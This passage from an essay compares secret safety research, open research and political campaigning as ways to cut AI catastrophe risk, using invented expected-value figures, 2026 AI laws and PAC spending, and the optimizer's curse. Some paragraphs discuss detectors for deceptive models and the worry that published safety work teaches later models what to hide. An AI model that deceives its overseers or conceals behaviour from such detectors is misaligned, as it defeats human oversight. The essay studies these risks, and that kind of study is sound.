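The cases also differ from AI safety in ways that affect how well secrecy works. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*, so a few people could keep results unpublished. AI researchers can post papers online themselves and take ideas with them when they change employers. The physicists also had a common enemy and eventually a wartime government to organise them. A single refusal undid Szilard's pact, and a pact among competing AI companies would have to survive without a common enemy or a government to organise it.

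### A current closed project

Safe Superintelligence has an explicit safety goal but has published very little research. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that their first product would be a safe superintelligence and that they wouldn't release anything before it. In April 2025 news outlets reported that investors had valued the company at $32 billion. Gross left that summer and Sutskever became chief executive.

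Outsiders can verify who founded the company, what the founders promised and roughly how much investors think it is worth. None of this helps them judge whether its safety methods work. A high valuation may only mean that investors expect the company to build powerful AI.

Safe Superintelligence has one advantage over MIRI in that it intends to build the decisive system itself, so it wouldn't have to persuade another developer to adopt its research. That plan also makes it more exposed to Kokotajlo's objection that too few people would check a secretly built system for faults. Having no products reduces the commercial pressure to hurry, but it also leaves the company without customers who might discover problems early. If the company gave an independent group enough access, the group could do some of that checking without revealing the company's methods, as METR did at Anthropic.

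## What can political action achieve, and how can it backfire?

In the invented example, a successful law has a payoff of 100 units, twice that of successful research. The main argument for such a large payoff is that a law could delay dangerous AI, giving every safety researcher more time. Political action also has the highest chance of harm in the example, because campaigns can provoke opponents or produce bad rules.

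### Does buying time beat doing research?

Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued in 2022 that more alignment researchers should work on "buying time". Most of their examples involved persuading AI companies, for instance by testing models for dangerous behaviour, but the argument applies equally to laws.

One reader put it as simple arithmetic. Suppose a researcher produces x units of alignment research a year and powerful AI is n years away. If she spends those years on research, she contributes xn units. If she instead delays powerful AI by m years, and w researchers as productive as she is use the extra time, the field gains xmw units. Delay is better when

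mw > n

One estimate described earlier put the number of safety researchers at 2,500. With that many researchers and ten years left, a delay of a day and a half would be worth as much as her next ten years of research.

This result assumes that she is certain to cause the delay. If she only has some chance of causing a one-year delay, that chance must be above 10/2,500, or 1 in 250, for campaigning to do more good than research. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 campaigners together raise the chance of such a delay by 50 percentage points. Each adds 1 in 1,000 on average, so each would have done more good as a researcher.

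One sceptical reply is based on the number of people on each side. Suppose 30,000 people work on capabilities and 300 on alignment, and an alignment researcher spends n years on political action instead. If she can slow capabilities only as much as an average capabilities worker speeds them up, she delays powerful AI by n/30,000 years. That gives the 300 alignment researchers n/100 more years of work in total, a hundredth of what she could have done herself. To match her own research, she would have to be 100 times better at slowing AI down than the average capabilities worker is at speeding it up. A law might give her that much influence, since it can bind all 30,000 at once, but she would share the credit with everyone else who campaigned for it.

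Larsen and his co-authors thought the simple formula undervalues delay for two reasons. First, time just before powerful AI arrives should be worth more than time now, because the field will be larger, researchers will know what the decisive system looks like, and AI assistants could make a year of research 5 to 10 times as valuable. If it is 5 times as valuable, the break-even chance falls to 1 in 1,250, and campaigning becomes the better choice for the 500 campaigners. Second, the best alignment researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, so a median researcher who turns to politics gives up little, and any delay she causes gives the best researchers more time.

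If faster AI progress leaves the researcher three years instead of ten, she gives up less work, so the break-even chance falls to about 1 in 830. But her law must then pass and take effect within those three years.

The extra time may also be badly used. If alignment research is unproductive in general, x is lower for both choices, so both are worth less but the better one stays the same. It would be worse if AI companies used the time better than safety researchers did. Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that computing power would build up during a pause, so capabilities might jump almost overnight when it ended. He thought people who foresaw this might keep extending the pause. An endless pause would deprive the world of AI's benefits, but the sudden jump is the bigger worry in a comparison that counts only catastrophe risk.

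Delay can also backfire by slowing the most careful companies, which might let a less careful one build the decisive system. Larsen and colleagues recognised this risk, and Larsen considered it the strongest argument against buying time. In 2022 they guessed that the leading companies were more than six months ahead of less careful competitors. Amodei's remark that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that a careful company now has less room to slow down alone. A national law avoids this problem among American companies, but not between them and foreign ones.

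### Laws and promises so far

None of the main American measures passed by late 2026 requires a company to delay training a model. The state laws mostly require companies to disclose information, and disclosure rules are easier to pass than mandatory delays.

According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed state senator Scott Wiener's AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024 because he thought it was too broad and might stifle innovation. Wiener later got another AI law passed, and voters elected him to Congress in November 2026.

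New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 but takes effect only on 1 January 2027, as WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Nobody can yet say how well companies will comply. The Act's direct effect on catastrophe risk is probably small, since a company can report an incident and carry on. It could matter more if the reports persuade legislators to pass a stronger law.

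The main result of political action in Washington is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because it is voluntary, no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it, but an auditor with real access could still find problems that a company had missed or hidden.

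It is hard to say how much credit campaigners deserve for the accord, because it followed a summer of AI-enabled hacks that might have led the White House to act anyway. But Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York each wrote a state bill and spent months getting it passed, so their contribution to those laws was probably large, even if the laws change little.

### What did the AI election money buy?

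Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts*, Mesa (2026) counted at least 54 Democratic seats in the Senate and 253 in the House, with some races undecided.

Two networks of political action committees (PACs), which raise money to influence elections, had spent heavily to support or oppose candidates based on their positions on AI. Public First wants stricter regulation and has support from Anthropic and people who work on AI safety. Leading the Future wants light federal rules, and its funders include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The figures below come from NDTV Profit, which published them while some races were still undecided.

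| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Reported spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates who won | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

Leading the Future's higher win rate doesn't show that it had more influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. In a hypothetical example, one group supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, and its support doesn't change those chances. It can expect 38 victories. Another group supports ten candidates and raises each one's chance from 30% to 40%. It can expect only four victories, but without its help the expected number would have been three.

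Close races are better evidence of what political money can do, though nobody can observe how they would have gone without it. A Public First PAC spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her North Carolina primary. On the other side, a super PAC close to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into Senator Darline Graham's campaign in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, and she lost. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), both networks largely stayed out of general elections after fighting over primaries, so most of their November victories are weak evidence of their money's effect.

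Even when a group's preferred candidate wins, that candidate may not support its policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, has called for federal guardrails on AI.

Its money may still be useful for blocking laws. As Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. They then need the president's signature. With 54 Democrats, supporters of a strict AI law would need at least six Republicans. Opponents can win by persuading far fewer people, so each dollar they spend on access to legislators probably achieves more than a dollar spent by supporters.

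### The Bores primary

Neyman forecast what a donation to Bores could achieve. Bores then lost the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026. With most of the votes counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores 35%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

Reports of the spending differ because they count different things:

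| Source of money | Amount | Part of the $27 million total? |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First network), for Bores | More than $13 million | Yes |
| You Can Push Back, for Bores | $3.3 million | Yes |
| DREAM NYC, for Bores | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Leading the Future, against Bores | More than $8 million | Yes |
| Michael Bloomberg, for Lasher | At least $10 million | No |
| AI company employees, directly to Bores | More than $450,000 | No |

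The first three rows add up to the $19 million that several outlets report for the pro-Bores side. NDTV Profit's later figure of $15 million covers only Public First. It is higher than the $13 million in the table, possibly because it includes spending that became known after the primary.

Rogelberg says the $27 million came from two AI companies, which is too simple. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive, funded You Can Push Back, and Brockman gave to Leading the Future personally. The total also makes the contest look more lopsided than it was. Including Bloomberg's money, outside groups and donors spent at least $18 million against Bores or for Lasher, nearly as much as they spent for Bores.

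Leading the Future's attack may have helped Bores. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi was 10% when the group entered the race in November 2025, and 31% the day before the vote. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who is not a neutral observer, told Axios that the backlash had lifted Bores from single digits in the polls to within a few thousand votes of a seat (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). But the safety PACs were also spending by then, and Bores was getting favourable national coverage, so it is hard to separate the effect of the backlash from theirs. A poll in April had him nine points behind, while the polls in May put the gap at four points or less, and some had him ahead.

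The result suggests that extra money quickly became less useful. At Neyman's rate of $85,000 for each percentage point of winning probability, $19 million would have raised that probability by more than 220 points, which is impossible. Neyman was estimating the value of early donations to the campaign itself, but PACs spent much of their money late. His rate can't apply to the later millions, which a donor should have expected to help far less.

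Electing Bores might also have made less difference than it seemed. The benefit depends on how his actions in Congress would have differed from Lasher's, and the two might often have voted the same way on AI. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a national moratorium on building data centres. Bores had made AI his main subject and might have written bills that Lasher won't, so his election could have mattered beyond his vote, but still less than if Lasher had opposed regulation.

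Leading the Future also wanted to show other politicians that leading a push for regulation was dangerous, while Public First wanted to show that it would protect anyone who did. Neither clearly succeeded. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either side. OpenAI employees objected so strongly to the campaign against Bores that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. The cryptocurrency industry had tried the same tactic in 2024, when it spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown lost that year but won another Senate race in 2026.

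### Could AI safety become a partisan cause?

A campaign that makes AI safety more popular with only one party can lose the votes it needs from the other. An AI safety bill needs 60 votes to pass the Senate. Suppose, for illustration, that all 54 Democratic senators support it. If a fifth of the 46 Republicans join them, the bill gets 63 votes and can pass. If the issue becomes so partisan that only a twentieth do, it gets 56 and fails.

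Voters had no clear preference between the parties on AI early in 2026. NBC News (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports that 20% of them thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% chose Democrats, while most of the rest said neither or both equally. However, 56% of Democrats already viewed AI negatively, compared with 33% of Republicans. Fox News (2026) found Democrats ahead by 51% to 46% in April, within the margin of error.

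By November some of the difference had carried over into voting. A climate advocacy group's exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). However, the group has an interest in that result, and Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reports that Democrats led on almost every issue in NBC's exit poll and that voters cared most about the economy.

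The same NBC exit poll is the best evidence on whether AI influenced votes. Two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and a majority called AI data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Yet Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that only 3% named data centres as the country's most important issue in NBC's October poll. Both figures can be right, because data centres can matter to a voter without being their top issue, but they don't show that AI changed the result. Democrats who ran adverts about data centres tended to do worse than those who didn't, though this may be because their opponents had also turned against data centres.

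Opposition to data centres still crosses party lines. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans told exit pollsters they didn't want one built nearby, although they mostly voted Republican anyway. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI bill the White House opposed, won his state Senate race after criticising AI money. Public First also supports Republicans. AI safety therefore hasn't become a purely Democratic cause, but a campaign that treats it as one could make it so.

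Voters can also favour policies that do little for AI safety. Their main worry about data centres is higher electricity prices, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours building them. It counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres and reported that opponents of the centres won all but two. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Local limits on data centres might slow AI slightly by making computing power scarcer, but they don't make companies test their models. A safety campaigner who counts these limits as victories will overestimate how much she has achieved.

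### Opponents, weak rules and secrecy

A political campaign can provoke opposition. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that its founders were responding directly to Anthropic's work on state AI laws. If he is right, one harm of that work is a large, lasting fund for fighting regulation. Some of the donors might have organised anyway once laws threatened their investments, so Anthropic's work may have caused only part of the fund. The Bores race suggests that opponents of regulation can also provoke a response, since their attack on Bores brought more than $19 million to his side.

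Campaigners can also win a law that does more harm than good. In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, said with little confidence that a pause on building larger models would be bad if it had patchy enforcement, let chips and algorithms keep improving, and rested on executive orders that the next administration would probably reverse. Such a pause would use up political support while leaving companies ready to catch up as soon as it ended.

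A weak law may also block a stronger one. Suppose a strong law is worth 100 units and has a 10% chance of passing, so its expected benefit is 10. A campaigner could first try for a weak law worth 5 units, with a 60% chance of passing. If the weak law passes and legislators then feel they have dealt with AI, the chance of the strong law falls to 4%. The expected benefit becomes

0.6 × (5 + 4) + 0.4 × 10 = 9.4

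so she would have done better to leave the weak law alone. If the weak law cuts the strong law's chance only to 7%, the total is 11.2 and trying for it is worthwhile. The break-even point is a loss of five percentage points. These numbers are invented, and a weak law can also raise the chance of a stronger one, for example by revealing incidents that alarm the public.

A law can also block other laws directly, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done to state laws. The White House accord has no legal power to do this, but politicians could cite it as a reason to wait. In California, supporters got another law passed after losing SB 1047, which is some evidence that one setback doesn't end the effort.

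Campaigners can lose credibility through their methods. Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First PACs, lists transparency as its top AI policy issue. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to its PACs from donors it didn't name. Anthropic's $20 million gift couldn't be the source, because its terms forbade using the money to influence federal elections. Leading the Future, which opposes Public First on transparency rules for AI, named all the donors to its super PAC. Concealing donors is legal and common, and an anonymous gift can't cause the kind of catastrophe that an untested model might. But opponents can easily attack a group that calls for transparency while concealing its donors, and a legislator who suspects that a safety group is serving a company may discount even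 its sound arguments.

Finally, rules can make AI development harder to observe. A law that applies only to publicly released models gives companies a reason to keep their strongest models internal, where Kokotajlo thought too few people would check them. Heavy penalties for reported incidents could also discourage staff from looking for them. The evidence for these effects is indirect, because no strict American law has been in force long enough to test them. Cato mentions a $15 billion expansion of Google's data centres in Malaysia as opposition grew in the United States, but Google may have planned this anyway. Legislators can reduce the risk by basing a law on something other than release. Utah's failed bill applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, so a developer couldn't have avoided it by withholding a release.

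### Would advocacy damage the AI safety community?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who then worked at OpenAI, worried in 2023 about how campaigning would change the people who did it. He described two possible futures for people who work on AI safety. In one, they know the latest models better than anybody else, the best young researchers want to join them, and governments can draw on their expertise when the public demands regulation. In the other, they come to resemble the environmental movement. They reach more people but drive away many competent researchers, exaggerate the risks of current models to win support, and oppose useful alignment work much as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power. The resulting laws are messy and have many loopholes.

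Ngo admitted that he had exaggerated both futures, and he thought that public advocacy for strong rules could be valuable. He has also warned that raising awareness without concrete proposals can encourage a race, including the founding of new AI companies such as OpenAI. Dickens similarly complained that talk of AI's importance encouraged people to build it.

One reply was that anyone could tell the opposite story. Safety researchers might make slow progress on narrow problems, fail to prevent a catastrophe, and draw talented people into capabilities work. Advocates might build broad coalitions and move hundreds of billions of dollars into solutions, as the environmental movement did for clean energy. Ngo answered that money speeds up alignment research much less than it speeds up renewable energy, because success in alignment is harder to measure and the goal changes faster.

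The reply is right that research has comparable risks. RLHF may have brought forward ChatGPT and the race that followed, and reassuring safety results can lead a company to release a dangerous model. But the reply doesn't resolve Ngo's worry about expertise. Two years of campaigning would achieve little if nobody on the campaigners' side could tell a legislator what a useful safety test looks like.

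Another reply was that people had turned to advocacy because powerful AI seemed closer and research might not finish in time. MIRI later gave this reason for its own turn to policy. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, the cultural damage matters less, since environmentalism took years to develop the habits Ngo dislikes. The argument is weaker for someone who expects powerful AI to take 20 years, because the field would have to work within whatever culture its campaigns create.

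### Quiet lobbying and public campaigns

Much of Ngo's worry is about public campaigns. Privately helping a Senate office draft a testing requirement is also political work, but it is much less likely to alienate researchers or turn voters against the other party.

Quiet work suits technical questions that few voters follow. It requires persuading only the people who write and vote on a bill, and it lets politicians of both parties agree without losing face. It is weaker when a powerful group objects. Nvidia's lobbying over chip sales and the White House's letter to Utah both succeeded quietly, but Nvidia and the White House already had power or access, and the letter only had to stop something. A small safety group that wants to pass a law has neither advantage.

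Public campaigns can apply pressure that a small group cannot. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said after the midterms that members of Congress would fear being on the wrong side of voters on AI more than they feared the industry's spending, according to a syndicated report in NDTV Profit. But it is hard to keep that pressure on the right subject. In January 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other over the previous year. Data centres then gave voters a concrete reason to care, but campaigners who wanted safety testing had to compete with those who wanted cheaper electricity.

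Quiet work has risks too. Outsiders can't correct mistakes in proposals they never see, and hidden lobbying looks worse than open lobbying if a journalist exposes it. Connor Leahy and a co-author also criticised people who privately want AI progress to stop but publicly ask only for what seems feasible. If everyone does this, politicians never learn how many experts support stronger measures, and those measures continue to seem extreme. A lobbyist can avoid this by stating her full view even when asking for something modest, though some politicians may then take her less seriously.

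The invented figures below divide the political route in two, using the same units as the earlier example.

| | p | B | q | H | V | V if harms are half as large | V if harms are twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet lobbying | 3% | 60 | 4% | 20 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Public campaigning | 4% | 150 | 25% | 20 | 1.0 | 3.5 | −4.0 |

Public campaigning and lobbying each have the same expected value as the single political route in the original example. Public campaigning does much better if the harms are smaller than expected and much worse if they are larger, because its expected harm is five sixths of its expected benefit. Someone who worries about backlash can therefore reject a public campaign and still have a reason to lobby. A public campaign can also make legislators willing to meet a lobbyist, but one that attacks a party can make half of them refuse.

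## How far can the estimates be trusted?

Choosing the route with the highest estimated expected value creates a statistical problem, even if everyone estimates honestly.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that an option chosen for its high estimate will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased (their errors average out to zero). An option usually reaches the top of a ranking partly because it is good and partly because its estimate happened to be too high.

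Suppose all three routes are really worth 0.5 units and the researcher's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them fall within one unit of the truth. (The unit values and errors in this section are invented unless a source is named.) The highest of her three estimates will average 1.35, so if she picks the route with that estimate, she will be disappointed by 0.85 units on average. With 30 equally good options, the average disappointment would be about 2 units, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

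The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. If three options are spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the best option ranks first 73% of the time. With a spacing of three standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the best option ranks first 98% of the time. The disappointment figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after finding that a faulty simulation had understated the curse.

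The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that choosing the option with the highest estimate isn't necessarily a bad decision (Gelman, *The optimizer’s curse*, 2026). If the researcher is equally unsure about every route, the one with the highest estimate is still her best choice, but she should expect less from it than she estimated. If she is much less sure about some routes than others, her ranking can be predictably wrong, because rough estimates are more likely to be far too high.

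The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated this with 30 imaginary charities. For half of them, the errors in the estimates were half as large as the real differences between charities, and for the other half they were twice as large. The two groups were equally good on average, but the highest estimate belonged to the group with larger errors 93% of the time. A donor who ignored that group would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who gave to the charity with the highest estimate.

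### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the researcher would have believed about the project before estimating its value. If the prior and the errors both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, then

corrected value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × m

where w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here m is the average value of similar projects, s is the standard deviation of their true values, and e is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. As e grows, w shrinks and the corrected value moves towards m.

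Suppose the researcher estimates that political action is worth 4 units, with an error of 3, and that secret research is worth 1 unit, with an error of 1. Her prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For political action, w is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1, so the corrected value is 0.4. For secret research, w is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5, so the corrected value is 0.5. Secret research now ranks first, although its original estimate was only a quarter of the estimate for political action.

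This result depends heavily on the prior. The next table keeps the mean at 0 and changes only the standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of the prior (s) | Political action | Secret research | Higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.20 | Secret research |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Secret research |
| 1.29 | 0.63 | 0.63 | Equal |
| 2 | 1.23 | 0.80 | Political action |

The mean matters just as much. With s back at 1, political action ranks first again if similar projects are worth more than 0.25 units on average. If they average −0.5, political action has a corrected value of −0.05, slightly worse than doing nothing, while secret research is still worth 0.25.

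The two routes may also need different priors. As titotal points out, the correction depends on the size of the error compared with the real differences between projects. Political projects may differ more than research projects do, since most bills change little but a strong national law could bind every American developer. If s is 3 for political action, its corrected value is 2. The researcher's estimate of secret research might also be less accurate than she thinks. If its error is 3 instead of 1, the corrected value of secret research is only 0.1.

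Nobody knows the right prior for AI safety. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) gives the example of BeerAdvocate, a website that adds ten imaginary reviews at the average rating to every beer so that a few enthusiastic customers can't push one to the top. The site didn't explain why it chose ten instead of one or a hundred, and the article recalls that its rankings changed dramatically when it adopted a weaker prior. A political campaigner would also have to decide whether to compare her project with other AI campaigns, all lobbying or all attempts to prevent catastrophes. BeerAdvocate at least knows the average rating of its beers, but nobody has measured the average effect of any of these groups on AI risk.

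A commenter on *How much do you believe your results* objected that the correction hardly matters if a few projects are vastly better than the rest, since a project ten standard deviations above average will still stand out despite ordinary errors. This is a good objection where researchers can run large trials and know how big their errors are. It is weaker for AI safety, where an estimate may be high because someone multiplied several optimistic guesses, so the largest estimates may also have the largest errors.

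Some errors affect every route equally and don't change the ranking. If the researcher thinks the baseline risk is twice as high as it is, she may double her estimate of the value of all three. titotal warns that applying the full correction to such shared errors would overcorrect, and a badly chosen correction can make estimates worse.

The reversal in the example is therefore a poor reason to choose secret research, though it does justify distrusting a fourfold lead based on rough guesses. The researcher can respond by checking her favourite option most carefully, especially the guesses that most affect its estimate. That reduces e, which helps whichever prior is right.

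### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Critics of expected value also worry that it favours absurd gambles. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson calls a theory fanatical if a large enough finite prize can always make a gamble better than a safe alternative, however small the chance of winning and however good the alternative.

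Wilkinson argues that avoiding this result is worse than accepting it, though many people think it shows that something is wrong with expected value. Suppose someone can save one life for certain, and will always accept a chance 1% smaller than the last if it would save ten times as many lives. Each trade looks attractive, but after 10,000 of them her chance of saving anyone is below 1 in 10^43. To avoid the final gamble she must refuse one of the trades, and it is hard to say which.

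She could instead value each extra life less as the total grows, with an upper limit on how much extra lives can add. Her choice might then depend on how many happy lives the world had already contained, so she might need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt before deciding whether to fund research today. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational and defends the argument against later objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

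He also distrusts the intuition that fanaticism must be wrong, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when it had a 1 in a million chance. This weakens the intuition, but it doesn't show that the donor should take the gamble.

The researcher can compare the three routes without settling this dispute. No project can reduce the risk by more than its baseline level. If that level is 10%, a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success has an expected reduction of at most one in ten trillion, and almost any ordinary project will do better. The enormous value of the future doesn't change the ranking, because it multiplies the value of every route equally. It would matter if she were comparing AI safety with malaria nets, or if one route mainly prevented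 a much worse kind of catastrophe, such as suffering on a vast scale.

Even when AI safety is compared with other causes, the probabilities may be too large for the charge of fanaticism to apply. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people working in AI safety put the chance of human extinction within a decade at figures like 10%, 20% or 50%. Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* (2022), argues that people routinely take precautions against one-in-a-million risks without seeming fanatical.

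A safety researcher's own chance of making a difference is far smaller than the chance of a catastrophe, and a critic could reply that she should look at the smaller number. The estimates described earlier put the expected reduction in risk from one researcher at about 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 100 million on deliberately low assumptions. The first figure is ten times larger than one in a million, and the second is a hundred times smaller. Both are still enormous compared with 1 in 10^100. She would also be contributing to a collective effort with a much better chance of success, which would not happen if everyone with a small individual chance stayed away.

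Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate, so the optimizer's curse affects them especially strongly. GiveWell considered a claim that an action is worth X units, with an error as large as the claim itself. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the corrected value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 units is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. With this prior, exaggerating the payoff makes a poorly supported project less attractive. But the result depends on the normal distribution, which gives extreme values almost no probability. Someone who expects a few projects to be extraordinarily valuable would discount such claims less.

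### Not knowing whether the work helps or harms

The researcher may be unsure whether her work would do more good than harm. The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two versions of this problem. In the first, simple cluelessness, an action has unpredictable consequences, but we have no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. For example, stopping to talk to a colleague might change when he drives home and whom he meets, with huge effects over several centuries. Since the good and bad possibilities look alike, it seems reasonable to treat them as cancelling out.

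Complex cluelessness means having specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and no obvious way to weigh them. Publishing the detector could help developers catch a deceptive model. It could also persuade them to release a model they should have kept back, or teach later models what to hide. These possibilities don't cancel out just because nobody knows which matters more.

If two options were exactly equal, adding 0.1 units to one would make it better. But suppose open research could reasonably be worth anything from −1.5 to 1.5 units, as in the worked example when the harm multiplier varied between 2 and 0.5. After adding 0.1 units, its value could still be positive or negative. The researcher could take the middle of the range, but someone with equally reasonable assumptions might choose a number with the opposite sign.

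Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at the foundation Open Philanthropy, described a similar problem. Whenever he investigated an AI-related project, he concluded that it was nearly as likely to do harm as good, so he mostly supported indirect work such as developing talent. But the people he helps will eventually face the same problem when they choose their own projects. If he could confidently estimate a 52% chance of good and a 48% chance of harm, he could still calculate an expected value. He would be clueless in Greaves's sense only if he had no good reason to prefer those odds to the reverse.

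Two people on an effective altruism forum debated how much alignment research has this problem. One worried that teaching AI systems human values could make some failures worse than extinction, because a mistake that reversed a system's goal might lead it to pursue what people most want to avoid. OpenAI once made a small-scale version of this mistake when a bug reversed the training signal for a version of GPT-2.

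The other participant compared AI safety to a new board game. One team studies the rules for an hour while an equally skilled team throws them away and watches television. The first team has no evidence that its plans will work, but most people would bet on that team. Similarly, it seems better for someone to study what happens if a cosmic ray changes a number inside an AI system than for nobody to think about it. He accepted that some publications could be good or bad depending on a person's values and beliefs, but thought most technical safety research was at worst harmless. The first participant thought nearly all of it was ambiguous.

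The board game comparison is more convincing for secret research than for open research, because reckless developers can also use published safety results. The comparison fits politics even less well, because a campaign can create new opponents. Both participants expected AI governance projects to be ambiguous more often than technical ones.

Philosophers have also begun to study unawareness, which arises when someone hasn't thought of an important possibility and so can't assign it a probability. An adviser listing the consequences of keeping fission research secret could easily have missed that the silence would alert Georgy Flerov. A researcher has probably spent far more time looking for ways her project could help than for ways it could fail, so she is more likely to have missed bad consequences than good ones. This weakens the response that unforeseen good and bad consequences should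 cancel out.

The best reply to these doubts is that they apply equally to doing nothing. If the researcher keeps quiet about her detector, a company may release a deceptive model that the detector would have caught, or Congress may write a testing law without knowing that such a test exists. If she can't tell whether publishing or silence is better, her uncertainty gives her no reason to prefer either.

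### Who makes the estimates?

The errors discussed so far have been honest and random. People also tend to overrate work they enjoy, are good at or have spent years doing. This may have influenced Christiano's view of RLHF and Amodei's view of the "Race to the Top". Both views could still be right, but a sceptic has more reason to check their estimates than those of someone with nothing to gain.

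Even sincere people will overrate their own route if they chose it because of their estimates. If 1,000 people estimate the value of political action with errors whose standard deviation is one unit, and the 100 most optimistic become campaigners, those campaigners will overestimate its value by about 1.75 units on average. The same happens when the people most optimistic about research become researchers. Asking campaigners about politics and researchers about research would therefore produce two inflated estimates, and the larger one might come from the group whose members disagreed more before choosing.

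Open work lets outsiders correct such mistakes. Tim Nieman, a consultant, told Smith and Winkler about the error in their simulation. A forecaster corrected the baseline risk in Hazem's published model. Either error could have gone uncorrected for much longer in a private memo.

Secret projects get less of this checking, and donors who rely only on expected value may make the problem worse. GiveWell warned that such donors give charities a reason to announce ambitious programmes and withhold any information that might lower the estimates. A secret safety project also has a legitimate reason to withhold that information.

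A secretive group can exaggerate the danger of sharing its ideas as well as their value. Thomas Kwa now thinks the risk of sharing his team's work at MIRI was about a third of what he would have estimated at the time. A secretive group could test its judgement by giving dated forecasts to an independent reviewer, for example that a method will work on a larger model within a year. The reviewer could later publish how many came true without describing the method.

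Relying on intuition instead of calculation wouldn't remove these biases. titotal argues that gut feelings are also estimates and can be even less accurate. A written calculation at least lets other people find the doubtful numbers.

### Which quantities could someone measure?

| Quantity | What someone could measure | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Success of research (p) | How often developers adopt published safety methods, and how quickly | Whether they would have found an equally good method anyway |
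| Success of political action (p) | Votes gained from advertising that a campaign assigns to districts at random | Whether one legislator changes a law |
| Payoff (B) | How many deceptive answers a detector catches in current models | How much it reduces the chance of catastrophe |
| Chance of harm (q) | Known leaks, and improvements in capability from safety methods | Leaks that nobody noticed, and harms that take years to appear |
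| Size of harm (H) | Damage from smaller incidents | How much a leak or bad law raises the chance of catastrophe |

The estimates in the first two rows could be improved the most. Someone could review several hundred safety papers from 2020 and ask frontier companies which methods they use, although the companies might not answer fully. B and H will still depend mostly on judgement, because nobody can compare many worlds that had an AI catastrophe with many that avoided one.

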